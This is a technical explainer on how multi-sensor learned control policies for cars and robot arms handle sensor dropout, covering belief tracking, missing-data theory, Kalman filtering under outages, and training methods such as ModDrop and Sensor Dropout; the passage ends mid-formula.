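# Sensor dropout and missing modalities in multi-sensor learned control

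## How a learned policy uses several sensors, and how those sensors fail

In multi-sensor learned control, a trained neural network steers a car or moves a robot using readings from several sensors. The network computes a policy, a function that turns sensor readings, and sometimes a memory of earlier ones, into actions such as a steering angle or a set of joint positions. Each kind of reading is a modality, such as camera images, lidar points (distances measured with laser pulses), radar returns or joint angles. Two cameras count as two streams of one modality. A machine in daily use will eventually experience sensor loss while the policy is acting, meaning that a stream delivers nothing usable, or sensor degradation, meaning that the stream still arrives but in poor condition, for example blurred, late or frozen.

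Performance can drop after a sensor loss because the missing sensor provided information that no other sensor provides, and training cannot recover that information. Performance can also drop because the policy uses the remaining sensors badly even though they provide enough information, which training can fix. Much of the practical work on sensor loss is working out how much of a given drop comes from each cause.

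Designers train most policies by imitation learning or reinforcement learning. In imitation learning, a demonstrator performs the task while a computer records the sensor readings and actions, and training then fits the network to predict the actions from the readings. The demonstrator may be a person operating a robot remotely or, in a driving simulator, a program with access to the true positions of all the other cars. In reinforcement learning, the policy acts by trial and error and receives a numerical reward at each step, and training adjusts the policy to increase its expected total reward.

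### One control cycle in a car

*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) describes TransFuser v6, a driving policy that uses cameras, lidar and radar, the three usual automotive sensors. The policy was trained by imitation in the simulator CARLA. At each step, the cameras deliver images, the lidar delivers a cloud of 3D points, and four radar units deliver 75 detections each. Sub-networks called encoders turn the images and points into numerical features, which a fusion stage combines into a bird's-eye view, a top-down grid of the road around the car. A small learned module condenses the radar detections into features for individual objects, which go straight to the planner without passing through the fusion stage. The planner also receives the car's own status and three points along the intended route. It computes a path to follow and a target speed.

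In closed-loop control, the policy's actions affect its next sensor readings, because the car moves and other road users react. Small errors therefore matter, since a slightly wrong steering angle now gives a slightly unfamiliar view a moment later.

Real sensors also run at different rates, so even a system with no faults works with readings of slightly different ages. On the cars used to record *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), a widely used driving dataset, the cameras ran at 12 frames a second, the radars at 13 and the lidar at 20, so some lidar scans had no matching camera frame.

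### One control cycle in a robot arm

*DAM-VLA* (Vanjani, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a robot arm with a fixed camera overlooking the table and a second camera on the wrist, both at 25 frames a second. Joint positions and forces arrive 100 times a second. Sensors called joint encoders measure the joint angles, and such measurements of the robot's own body are called proprioception. The policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which builds on networks pretrained on images and text, takes a written instruction along with the sensor readings, and outputs actions.

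Encoding images is slow, so the system refreshes its image features only at every fourth inference step and holds them in a buffer in between. Force and joint features refresh at every control step. The part of the network that computes actions reads all the buffers each time, even if their contents are old. It produces an action chunk (a short sequence of joint and gripper commands) and replans about 5.5 times a second.

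Vanjani and colleagues designed these buffers for speed, but the buffers could also hide a camera failure from the policy. If frames stopped coming and no other software intervened, the buffer would keep the last features and the policy would continue to use them.

Robot arms get their force readings from different sources. The arm in *FAWAM* (2026) has a dedicated six-axis force sensor at the wrist, read at 120 Hz, while Vanjani and colleagues took force readings from the arm's internal estimates of joint torque. In the second design, the network receives force and joint readings as separate inputs, but both rely on the same hardware, so one fault could plausibly disable both.

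### What each sensor supplies

Cameras record colour, edges and lighting, so they are good for identifying objects but poor for judging distance. Lidar measures three-dimensional position accurately, but its points are sparse, are little help in identifying objects, and typically reach only 50 to 150 metres. Radar reaches 200 to 300 metres and measures speed directly through the Doppler effect, but its returns are even sparser and less precise.

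Lidar and radar provide much of the same benefit, at least in simulated driving. Nguyen and colleagues trained a separate version of their policy for each sensor set and tested it on Bench2Drive, a set of short routes. The driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions. Cameras alone scored 91.6 out of 100, cameras with lidar 94.7, cameras with radar 94.2, and all three 95.0. On routes of about two kilometres, the corresponding scores were 43, 52, 52 and 54. In both tests, adding either lidar or radar to the cameras gave most of the gain from adding both. Each version drove with the same sensors it was trained on, so these scores don't measure how the three-sensor policy performs if it loses its lidar during a drive.

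For an arm, the fixed camera shows the layout of the workspace and the wrist camera shows close detail near the gripper. *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that losing the single wrist camera can do more harm than losing both wider views. Joint sensors measure where the arm is, even in the dark. Force sensors detect contact, and *PSR* (2026) points out that two moments that look alike on camera can involve quite different contact forces and joint loads.

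How much force sensing helps depends heavily on the task. Vanjani and colleagues compared their full policy with a version trained without force, running 15 trials per task. Both versions succeeded every time at folding a scarf and sweeping beads, though sweeping took 40 seconds without force and 22.5 with it. Force raised the number of successes from 1 to 12 for inserting a plug into a socket, and from 0 to 14 for arranging Lego pieces. The average success rate over seven tasks rose from 58.1% to 95.2%.

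### Sorting the faults

*Fault Detection, Isolation, Identification and Recovery (FDIIR) Methods for Automotive Perception Sensors* (Goelles, Schlager and Muckenhuber, 2020) groups the faults of car sensors by cause: a defective internal part, a damaged cover, a layer of dirt or ice, a shifted mounting, bad weather, crosstalk from other sensors, and deliberate attack. For a policy, the cause matters less than whether the input stream is absent or degraded, whether the fault affects all or part of the stream, how long the fault lasts, and whether the policy receives any indication of it.

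| Fault | What reaches the policy | Extent | Duration | Announced? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cut camera cable | Nothing | Whole stream | Until repair | Usually, because frames stop arriving |
| Mud on a lens | A partly blocked image | Part of the picture | Until cleaning | Rarely |
| Frozen camera driver | The last image, over and over | Whole stream | Until restart | Only if software checks for fresh frames |
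| Late network packets | Old readings, or none in time | Whole stream | Brief, often recurring | Only if software checks time stamps |
| Joint encoder failure | A stuck, biased or missing angle | One joint | Permanent, or intermittent with a loose connector | Often not |

Degradation is the more varied problem. Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, went through a vehicle camera component by component and listed 26 failures. By their classification 24 of these can leave an altered image and only seven can leave no image at all. Five can do either: ice on the lens distorts the picture, while ice in the camera body can stop it. (This counts types of failure. Ceccarelli and Secci had no reliable data on how often each one happens.)

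The effect of a gap in the camera stream depends on how long it lasts and when the policy plans. An arm that replans 5.5 times a second leaves about 180 milliseconds between plans. A shorter gap may fall between two plans and have no effect, but if it covers the moment of planning, it affects every action in the next chunk. Jiang and colleagues tested a long loss by cutting a camera partway through a task and keeping it off until the end. In *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026) tested short losses by blanking all the cameras at random for one chunk in ten.

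Silent faults are worse than announced ones. Jiang and colleagues switch an availability flag from one to zero when a view is lost, so a policy built to read the flag can at least disregard that view. A frozen driver doesn't change the flag, and its frames pass any check that tests only whether a frame arrived. A shutter stuck shut produces an entirely black image, which still counts as delivered. A camera knocked out of position delivers sharp, fresh images from the wrong angle. Mounting faults like this have had little attention. Of the 95 publications on lidar faults that Goelles and colleagues reviewed, 46 mention adverse environmental conditions and two cover mounting problems.

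### Why redundancy does not protect by itself

A car with three overlapping kinds of sensor may still need all of them if its policy had every sensor throughout training. Such a policy has never had to act on fewer, and its training never rewarded it for being able to. Liu, Siravuru and colleagues (2017), in *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation*, warned early on that redundancy "can be a bane" if the policy relies heavily on all its inputs. They described a car that drives well with all sensors working but cannot drive at all once one fails.

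The clearest measurement comes from perception rather than control. *Investigating the Effect of Sensor Modalities in Multi-Sensor Detection-Prediction Models* (Mohta, Chou and colleagues, 2021) trained a network on real city driving to detect road users and predict their motion from lidar, radar and a front camera. It compared a network trained without a given sensor to one that had the sensor in training but lost it at test time. Higher is better for average precision, the detection score, and lower is better for position error.

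| Measure, and sensor removed | All sensors | Trained and tested without it | Trained with it, tested without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicle detection, radar | 85.8 | 85.8 | 81.2 |
| Vehicle position error after 3 s, radar | 36.0 cm | 37.3 cm | 41.3 cm |
| Cyclist detection in camera view, camera | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.6 |
| Cyclist detection all around, camera | 72.9 | 72.4 | 68.9 |

A network trained without radar detected vehicles just as well as one that had it, but the network trained with radar lost 4.6 points when radar was removed. That whole loss comes from poor use of the remaining sensors. Of the increase in position error, 1.3 cm comes from missing information and the other 4 cm from poor use. For cyclists in view of the camera, the network did no worse without the camera than one trained for its absence, so the drop there comes from missing information. In the last row,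 removing the camera seems to have hurt the detection of cyclists the camera could not have seen, perhaps because the zeros that replaced its features disturbed the fused picture as a whole. These are single figures without error ranges, so the half-point differences may be noise, though the 4.6-point loss for radar is harder to dismiss.

Mohta and colleagues could not run the same test on the lidar because their network uses lidar point positions to place the camera's features and cannot combine the remaining inputs without them. On a real robot in closed loop, performance can drop by far more than a few points. Shikada and colleagues found that a policy trained in the ordinary way fell from 14 successes in 30 trials to 2 when vision was lost intermittently.

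Redundancy also depends on sensors failing independently. But heavy snow can impair cameras and lidar together, and Ceccarelli and Secci list a rare fault in which a lidar's laser damages a camera's image sensor.

### Why one modality comes to dominate

A network can neglect a sensor even when it was available throughout training. The main explanations come from older work on classification rather than control. In *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019) trained networks to name the human action in video clips. Accuracy was 72.6% with images alone, 71.4% with images and sound, and 70.0% with images, sound and optical flow (a map of motion between frames). The larger networks could in theory have matched the image-only result by ignoring the extra inputs, but training did not find that solution. Wang and colleagues attributed this to larger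 networks' tendency to overfit and to each modality overfitting at its own rate, so that one training schedule cannot suit them all.

Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, proposed that such a network comes to rely on whichever modality it learns from fastest and then stops learning to use the others. They measured this by cutting the connection between a network's two branches and recording how much of its accuracy each branch lost. In a network that recognised hand gestures from colour and depth images, the colour branch lost 63% and the depth branch lost 1%. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, gave a theoretical account of why a jointly trained network can perform worse than the best single-modality network.

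Zhang, Latham and Saxe (2023), in *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks*, worked out the timing exactly for a simple case: a two-layer linear network that processes sensors A and B separately and adds the results at the end. If each sensor delivers a single number and the network learns A first, then

$$\frac{t_B}{t_A} = 1 + \frac{|c_A| - |c_B|}{\left|\,c_B - c_A c_{AB}/v_A\,\right|}$$

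Here *t* is the training time at which the network learns to use each sensor, *c_A* and *c_B* are the covariances of each sensor with the correct output, *c_AB* is the covariance between the sensors, and *v_A* is the variance of A. The denominator is the part of B's covariance with the output that A does not account for. Suppose the correct output is the sum of the two readings and A's standard deviation is twice B's. If the sensors are uncorrelated, the network takes four times as long to learn to use B as to learn to use A. It takes five times as long at a correlation of 0.5 and almost seventeen times as long at 0.9, and at a correlation of 1 it never learns to use B.

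This is a problem for backup sensors, because the more closely a backup duplicates the main sensor, the less training pushes the network to learn from it. Zhang and colleagues also showed that the modality a network learns first is not necessarily the one that contributes more to its output. When the network merged its inputs at the first layer, it learned both modalities at nearly the same time, so the point of fusion affects when each is learned. Researchers are still working on the imbalance, for example in *Balancing Multimodal Learning via Functional Progress* (2026).

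None of these networks controls anything, and a linear network is much simpler than a driving policy, but driving policies can also come to depend too heavily on one input. Nguyen and colleagues found that an earlier version of their policy relied too much on the next route point. When that point lay in an adjacent lane, the car steered hard towards it and ignored the traffic. In robot arms, vision tends to be the dominant input, which Shikada and colleagues attribute to how much information images contain. Zhang and colleagues' result suggests another possible cause, which is how quickly a network learns to use each input. If so, knowing what each sensor measures would not be enough to predict which one a policy depends on.

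## What a policy can still know when a sensor is gone

After losing a sensor, a policy still has its other sensors, the fact that the stream has stopped, and perhaps a memory of earlier readings. The best performance any policy could achieve with this information doesn't depend on how a particular network was trained. It therefore sets the limit on what better training can recover.

### Tracking the state with sensors missing

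The standard model for acting on incomplete readings is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The world is in some state *s*, the policy takes an action *a*, and the world moves to a new state *s′* with probability *T(s′|s,a)*. Each state-action pair earns a reward, and a discount factor below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The policy has no direct access to the state and receives only readings whose probabilities depend on it. The goal is to maximize the expected return, which is the sum of discounted rewards. *Simple Masked Training Strategies Yield Control Policies That Are Robust* (Peri, Pandit and colleagues, 2024) describes sensor failure in walking and grasping robots in these terms.

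Since the state is hidden, the best a policy can do is keep a belief *b(s)*, a probability distribution over possible states given all past observations and actions. Andriotis, Papakonstantinou and Chatzi (2019), in *Value of structural health information in partially observable stochastic environments*, set out the usual result that the belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning it retains everything in the history that bears on the next action, so a policy with the correct belief needs no other memory.

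Each update has two steps. The first is a prediction, which uses the transition probabilities to work out where the world has probably gone since the last update. The second applies Bayes' rule to what has just arrived. With sensors missing, that includes the availability mask *m*, a list of ones and zeros marking which streams are present, as well as the readings themselves. If the sensors' errors are independent of each other and of the mask once the state is fixed, the new belief is

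$$b'(s') \;\propto\; P(m\mid s')\;\prod_{i:\,m_i=1} P(o_i\mid s')\;\sum_{s} T(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)$$

The sum is the prediction. The product includes only the sensors that are present, so a missing sensor contributes no factor and its reading doesn't need to be filled in. The first factor is the probability of this pattern of losses in state *s′*. It cancels when the belief is rescaled to sum to 1, unless it differs between states, in which case the missing readings are evidence about the state.

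Suppose a car drives where the air is dusty a tenth of the time, and its lidar misses a scan with probability 0.6 in dust and 0.02 in clear air. When a scan is missing, dust has weight 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 and clear air has weight 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018, so the probability of dust is 0.06/0.078, or about 0.77. When a scan arrives, the probability falls to about 0.04. The camera's reading multiplies each weight by a further factor. If a crisp image has probability 0.2 in dust and 0.9 in clear air, then a crisp image alongside a missing scan lowers the probability of dust from 0.77 to about 0.43.

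How a second missing scan changes the probability of dust depends on whether the losses are independent. If each scan fails independently and the dust lasts, two missing scans in a row put the probability of dust at 0.99. But if the 0.02 is the chance of a broken cable, equally likely in dust and clear air, and a broken cable stays broken, the second missing scan lowers the probability of dust to 0.67. After ten in a row it is down to 0.12, close to its starting value, because with a working cable at least one scan would almost certainly have arrived through the dust by then. A correct estimate therefore requires a state that includes the condition of both the cable and the air.

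All of this assumes a correct mask. If the camera freezes, its mask entry stays at one, and the update multiplies in the same old image at every step as if it were new. If one image multiplies the odds of an empty road over an obstacle by four, five copies multiply them by about a thousand. The belief then assigns very high probability to a scene that may have changed.

### Why the reading is missing

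Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out conditions under which an analyst can ignore the reason data are missing. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* credits him with the three categories of missing data now in general use. Wendland, Zubia and colleagues (2026), in *Missingness-MDPs*, applied these categories to POMDPs, and their definitions translate readily into control terms.

| Kind of missingness | What the chance of loss depends on | Example | Is the absence evidence? |
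| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing completely at random (MCAR) | Nothing in the state | A network that discards one packet in fifty, whatever the scene | No |
| Missing at random (MAR) | Only readings that did arrive | Software that switches off the lidar when the battery gauge reads low | No, once the policy has those readings |
| Missing not at random (MNAR) | Something the arriving readings do not supply | Dust that blocks the lidar; a force sensor that cuts out under heavy load | Yes |

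"Missing at random" (MAR) is a poor name, since it includes losses with a definite cause that the policy can observe. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, complain that writers have used the term inconsistently. The MAR case needs a slightly more general first factor in the belief update, the probability of the mask given both the state and the readings that arrived. This probability is the same for every state that fits those readings, so it cancels. Wendland and colleagues prove this for systems in which each feature of the state arrives either exactly or not at all.

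When a robot arm blocks its own camera, the images can be missing at random (MAR) or missing not at random (MNAR). Whether the forearm covers the lens depends on the joint angles. While the joint encoders work, the policy already has those angles, so the blocked view adds no information about the arm's position, and the images are MAR. If the elbow encoder has also failed, the images are MNAR, and the blocked view is useful because it rules out every elbow angle that would have left the camera clear.

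Wendland and colleagues stress that loss probabilities still matter for planning even when they cancel from the belief update. Suppose the arm blocks the camera 40% of the time when it reaches from the left and 5% of the time when it reaches from the right. Once the arm has moved, the policy can update its belief without either number, but it needs both to choose between the reaches, because they determine how likely it is to end up without a picture.

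Those probabilities usually have to be estimated from recorded data, which is difficult for some kinds of loss. If a force sensor cuts out above a certain load, the log has no force readings for the moments when it cut out, so in general the relation between load and dropout can't be estimated from the log, however much data it contains. Wendland and colleagues gave algorithms, with guarantees, for several kinds of loss that avoid this problem, and tested them on two small simulations: a doctor treating a patient, and a predator chasing a partly hidden prey. In the predator task with completely random losses, the algorithm that assumed such losses recovered their probabilities within 100 observations. When an algorithm's assumptions about the losses were wrong, its worst-case error stayed large.

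In the same experiments, PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, did much worse than planning with the estimated loss probabilities, even when the policy had memory. PPO had learned the best policy when nothing was missing, so the tasks themselves weren't too hard for it. The comparison somewhat favors the planner, which started with the true transition probabilities, while PPO had to learn from simulated experience. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that memory and enough training will automatically produce good belief tracking.

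### What random removal teaches

Sensor dropout removes whole sensor streams at random during training, without regard to the scene. Every artificial loss is therefore MCAR, and *P(m|s′)* is the same for every *s′*. A policy that fits this training perfectly will treat a missing lidar as no evidence about the scene. In the dust example, it will act as if the probability of dust were still 0.10, when the correct figure is 0.77.

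This can change the action. Suppose the penalty for keeping up speed is 10 in dust and 0 in clear air, while the penalty for slowing down is 2 in both. If the probability of dust is 0.10, keeping up speed has an expected penalty of 1, so the policy keeps going. At 0.77, the expected penalty rises to 7.7, so slowing down is better.

Including real sensor failures in the training data helps only up to a point. Suppose the recordings include real lidar failures and training also removes 30% of the scans at random. The lidar is then absent 72% of the time in dust and 31% of the time in clear air. If the policy can't distinguish real failures from artificial ones, a missing scan raises the probability of dust only to 0.20, about the point where slowing down and keeping up speed are equally good choices. Random removal still gives the policy practice at acting on the remaining sensors, which is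 its main benefit, but a policy can become very good at driving without lidar and still miss what the loss of the lidar implies about the conditions.

### More information can't lower the best achievable return

Any policy that runs on a camera can also run on a camera and a lidar, by discarding the lidar readings. So the best policy for both sensors must be at least as good as the best policy for the camera alone. A slightly more informative version of the argument compares choosing an action after seeing a reading with choosing it beforehand. If *Q(o,a)* is the expected return from action *a* after reading *o*, then

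$$\mathbb{E}_o\Big[\max_a Q(o,a)\Big] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}_o\big[Q(o,a)\big]$$

The action can vary with the reading on the left side but must be the same for every reading on the right. In the dust example, a car that can't tell whether its lidar is working should maintain its speed, for an expected cost of 1. A car that can tell should slow down when a scan is missing and otherwise maintain its speed, for an expected cost of 0.56. The mask alone therefore lowers the expected cost by 0.44, even if the scans have no other use.

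*Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) gives a short proof along these lines and calls the result a simple case of Blackwell's theorem, a classical result on comparing sources of information. Andriotis and colleagues, who study the inspection of ageing structures, derive the same result from the fact that the best achievable value is a convex function of the belief. This convexity means that a set of sharper beliefs is worth at least as much on average as the single belief that they average to. The researchers add that the guarantee need not hold for policies that are only locally optimal.

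The guarantee can fail by a wide margin for trained policies. *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) found that real robots did far better in unfamiliar positions when the policy had no proprioceptive input. Removing that input raised average success from 0% to 85% in tests with a changed height and from 6% to 64% in tests with a changed horizontal position. The policy with joint readings had overfitted to its training trajectories. Two wide-angle wrist cameras supplied the rest of the information the tasks needed, so the result doesn't suggest that robots can do without proprioception in general. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they added inputs to video classifiers.

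The theorem also requires the poorer set of readings to be a degraded copy of the richer one, produced from it without further reference to the state. *Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes. Problem Sets and Internet Supplement* (2016) calls this kind of comparison "quite finicky". Permanently removing a stream satisfies the condition, but a lidar that fails mainly in dust does not, because its failures depend on the state. In the cost example, if the scans never show dust directly, the expected cost is 0.56 with a lidar that fails in dust and 1 with one that never fails, because the failures indicate dust.

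### The specialist as a yardstick

A specialist policy is trained only for one fixed set of sensors. Comparing a general policy with it splits the damage from a sensor loss into two parts. Let *J_all* be the general policy's return with every sensor, *J_loss* its return after the loss, and *J_spec* the return of a specialist trained for the sensors that remain. Then

$$J_{all}-J_{loss} \;=\; (J_{all}-J_{spec}) \;+\; (J_{spec}-J_{loss})$$

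The first bracket estimates how much performance is lost because information is missing, and the second estimates how much is lost by using the remaining information badly. Mohta and colleagues found that vehicle detection dropped when they removed radar, and by this measure the entire drop came from poor use of the remaining information.

Both brackets are estimates, because the specialist is only one trained policy and may perform worse than the best possible policy for its sensors. If it does, the second bracket understates poor use by the size of that gap. The first bracket can be too high or too low, because the general policy may also perform below the best possible level when all its sensors work. In the proprioception experiment, the first bracket would be negative. The specialist therefore needs the same data, network size, training effort and access to memory as the general policy.

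If lidar losses happen mostly in dust, a comparison in clear weather doesn't measure how well the policies perform in the conditions where lidar is usually lost. A general policy that treats the loss as evidence of dust could also outperform the specialist it is compared with, because a specialist that never had a lidar doesn't get that information.

When a policy succeeds without a sensor, its remaining inputs must have been sufficient, whereas a failure may only mean that it used them poorly. Peri and colleagues tested the two-legged robot Cassie with up to four joint encoders missing, at the shins and tarsi (the lower parts of the legs). An ordinary policy, which received zeros in place of a failed sensor's values, fell over when it lost either shin encoder. A policy trained with random sensor removal and a mask walked with all four encoders missing. It covered eight feet in 7.7 seconds,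 compared with 10.1 seconds when all the sensors worked. Walking at exactly the commanded speed would have taken 9.7 seconds. The remaining sensors and the policy's memory therefore provided enough information for walking, and the ordinary policy fell because it used the available information poorly. Peri and colleagues ran only two trials per condition and deliberately did not remove the sensors that the underlying controller requires.

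A specialist that fails proves much less, since a better network or longer training might have succeeded. Showing that the information is gone takes an upper limit that applies to every possible policy. Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, derive such limits from two quantities. One is *q*, the best expected reward achievable without any reading. The other is *I*, the mutual information between the reading and the state, which measures how much a reading reduces uncertainty about the state. For a single decision with rewards between 0 and 1, one form of their bound is that no policy's expected reward can exceed the largest *p* for which

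$$p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\;\le\; I$$

If a blind policy scores 0.5 and the sensor supplies 0.1 nats of information, the limit is about 0.72. If the sensor supplies no information, the limit is 0.5.

The limit depends on the task as well as the sensor. In one of their examples, a robot has five steps to reach a goal without falling into lava. The sequence left, right, right gets it there from any starting position, so even with a useless sensor it earns an average reward of 3.425. The multi-step version of the bound is 3.5, so no policy using that sensor could do much better. But computing the bound requires a finite set of actions and a model that gives the probability of any reading in any state, and such a model is hard to write down for a camera in traffic. For most learned policies, the specialist remains the practical yardstick, although its performance gives only a lower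 bound on the limit.

### How uncertainty grows during an outage

Earlier readings can cover for a missing one for a while. How long depends on how quickly small errors grow, and for linear systems there is an exact answer. Suppose that the state is a single number that evolves as

$$x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+w_t,\qquad w_t\sim\mathcal N(0,q)$$

where *a* is the growth factor per step, *w* is random disturbance and *q* now stands for the variance of that disturbance. A sensor reports the state with some Gaussian noise. The belief is then a normal distribution, and the Kalman filter, a standard estimation algorithm, computes its mean and variance exactly. When a reading is missing, the filter carries out only the prediction step. The mean is multiplied by *a*, and the variance *P* becomes *a²P + q*.

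Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2004), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, asked what happens when each reading arrives with probability λ, independently of all the others. For a scalar system with growth factor above 1, the expected squared error stays bounded only if

$$\lambda \;>\; 1-\frac{1}{a^2}$$

At least 31% of readings have to arrive when *a* = 1.2, and at least 36% when *a* = 1.25. In a simulation at *a* = 1.25, raising the arrival rate from 30% to 40% cut the estimation error by a factor of about 1,000.

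An outage of *k* steps has a probability of roughly (1−λ)^*k*, and the squared error grows by a factor of *a*^(2*k*) over those steps. Long outages stay harmless on average only if their probability shrinks faster than the squared error grows, which requires (1−λ)*a²* to be below 1. This is the threshold condition rearranged. It doesn't depend on the sensor's noise, so a more accurate sensor lowers the error but doesn't let the system tolerate more losses. For systems with several dimensions, Sinopoli and colleagues had only upper and lower bounds in the general case. Mo and Sinopoli (2010) later computed the exact threshold under mild conditions in *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*.

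The threshold depends on how error is measured. *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* (2009) shows that for expected absolute error it is 1 − 1/*a*, or 17% at *a* = 1.2. If a fifth of readings arrived, the expected absolute error would stay finite but the expected squared error would not, because squaring gives so much weight to rare, very long outages.

Real losses also tend to come in runs. Mo and Sinopoli (2012), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, extended the analysis to a channel that switches between good and bad spells. The race argument then depends on the chance that an outage continues for another step. If outages last five steps on average, that chance is 0.8. Multiplying it by 1.2², the growth in squared error per step, gives 1.15. Because this is above 1, the expected squared error grows without limit even if 95% of all readings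 arrive. The overall share of readings that arrive is therefore a poor guide to whether a system can tolerate its outages.

For a single total outage, the useful number is how uncertain the state becomes after a given time. Take *a* = 1.1, a disturbance variance of 0.01 and a starting variance of 0.01. After *k* steps without readings,

$$P_k=a^{2k}P_0+q\,\frac{a^{2k}-1}{a^2-1}$$

After ten steps the variance is 0.067 + 0.273 = 0.340, so the standard deviation has risen from 0.10 to 0.58. Most of this comes from disturbances during the outage, amplified by the system's own growth. The growth factor makes a large difference:

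| Growth factor per step | Standard deviation at start | After 1 step | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 1.60 |

Suppose these are metres from the centre of a lane, with half a metre to spare on each side. With a growth factor of 1.1, a car whose controller keeps its best estimate of position exactly on the centre line will be outside the margin with probability 0.12 at the fifth step and 0.39 at the tenth, which is after one second at ten steps a second. With a growth factor of 0.9, the uncertainty levels off and the car could continue much longer.

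A policy can also lose performance when the sensor comes back. After the ten-step outage, the old estimate is so uncertain that a reading with noise variance 0.01 should get about 97% of the weight in the new estimate, compared with about 64% in normal running. A filter that keeps the normal weighting would leave a standard deviation of 0.22 after the first new reading, compared with 0.10 for the correct weighting. Sinopoli and colleagues also analysed fixed weightings. By their formula, a filter designed for uninterrupted readings needs about 45% of readings to arrive in the *a* = 1.25 example, while the adaptive filter needs 36%. To weight a returning sensor properly, a policy needs some record of how long it was gone, which the current mask alone doesn't provide.

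Of these results, the growth of uncertainty applies most firmly to a learned policy. On a system that meets the assumptions, no network can achieve a smaller expected squared error than the Kalman filter, however it is trained, so that part of the loss is due to missing information. When only one of several sensors fails, uncertainty grows only in what the remaining sensors don't measure. Cassie could keep walking because its other sensors still limited the uncertainty about how its legs were moving.

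The arrival threshold carries over less well. It concerns averages over unlimited time, but a real car leaves the road while its error is still finite. Its steering and tyres also stop behaving linearly. The theorems assume that the dynamics are known and that losses don't depend on the state. Sinopoli and colleagues noted that the second assumption fails in a pursuit game, where the target is more likely to go unseen near the edge of the sensor network. The theorems also don't cover how well a learned policy tracks the belief. A policy without memory can't carry an estimate through a total outage. A recurrent policy, which has an internal memory, can learn to approximate the belief update, but it may do so badly for outages longer than any in its training.

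## Training with sensors removed at random

A policy can learn to act through a sensor outage only if its training includes outages. Real outages are rare and slow to collect, so designers simulate them with sensor dropout, also called modality dropout. At each training step, a program replaces the values of randomly chosen sensor streams with zeros. The network computes an action from the remaining streams, and that action is scored as usual.

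Sensor dropout is named after ordinary dropout, which switches off single units inside a network at random to reduce overfitting. Ordinary dropout prepares a network poorly for losing a sensor, because the network can often make up for a missing unit using other units from the same sensor stream. When Peri and colleagues tried it on a simulated walking robot, switching off a fifth of the units made the policy somewhat more robust to a lost sensor, but with half the units off the policy struggled to learn at all. In simulated manipulation, two variants of dropout that blank out patches or whole feature maps of an image network did far worse than removing entire sensor streams.

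### ModDrop

Neverova, Wolf and colleagues (2015) developed the technique for gesture recognition in *ModDrop*, which classified Italian conversational gestures from video of each hand, the tracked positions of the upper-body joints, and sound. They first trained a separate network for each channel, then joined the networks through shared layers whose starting weights averaged the separate predictions. In the last stage, they let the shared layers learn connections between channels and zeroed each channel with probability 10% in every training example. Ideally, training would minimise the total error over every possible combination of channels. Random removal approximates this by training on one combination at a time.

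| Channel missing at test time | Accuracy without ModDrop | Accuracy with ModDrop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Sound | 84.1% | 92.6% |
| Video of both hands | 53.1% | 73.3% |
| Joint positions | 38.4% | 92.8% |

Both networks used ordinary dropout on their inputs, so the difference between them comes from removing whole channels during training. Without ModDrop, losing the joint positions lowered the score by 58 points. ModDrop recovered 54 of those points, so the other channels must have contained enough information to recover them. Losing both hands still lowered the score by 24 points with ModDrop, which may be because the remaining channels lacked the information or because the network had not learned enough.

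Neverova and colleagues also worked out what random removal does to the training objective in a simple one-layer network. Let *p* be the probability that a channel is present, *E* the ordinary error with all channels, and *s_k* the weighted sum that channel *k* contributes to the output. The average error under random removal is then approximately

$$\tilde E \;\approx\; pE \;-\; \kappa\,p(1-p)\sum_{k\neq m} s_k s_m$$

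where κ is a positive factor that depends on the slope of the output function. The second term contains only products of different channels. If two channels are unrelated, their products average out to zero and the term has no effect. If they are correlated, training can lower the error by making their contributions point the same way, so that each supports the other. This pushes against the tendency that Zhang and colleagues found in ordinary training, where a network is slow to learn from a sensor that closely duplicates another.

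### Sensor Dropout

Liu and colleagues argued that separate pretraining suits a fixed dataset but not reinforcement learning, where a policy's actions determine the data it trains on. A camera-only policy and a laser-only policy would encounter different situations and so learn to handle different inputs. Liu and colleagues instead trained the whole network together from the start, and named the method Sensor Dropout.

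Each sensor has its own encoder, and the network joins the encoders' outputs into one long vector. A list *c* of *M* ones and zeros, one for each sensor, determines which sensors' outputs stay in the vector. The method draws *c* from the 2^*M* − 1 combinations that keep at least one sensor, because independent coin flips would sometimes remove them all. With three sensors, if all seven combinations are equally likely, any given sensor is absent three times in seven, and all three are present only once in seven.

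Zeroing a block shrinks the sums that feed the next layer. To compensate, the method multiplies the surviving values by

$$\alpha_c=\frac{\sum_i K_i}{\sum_i c_i K_i}$$

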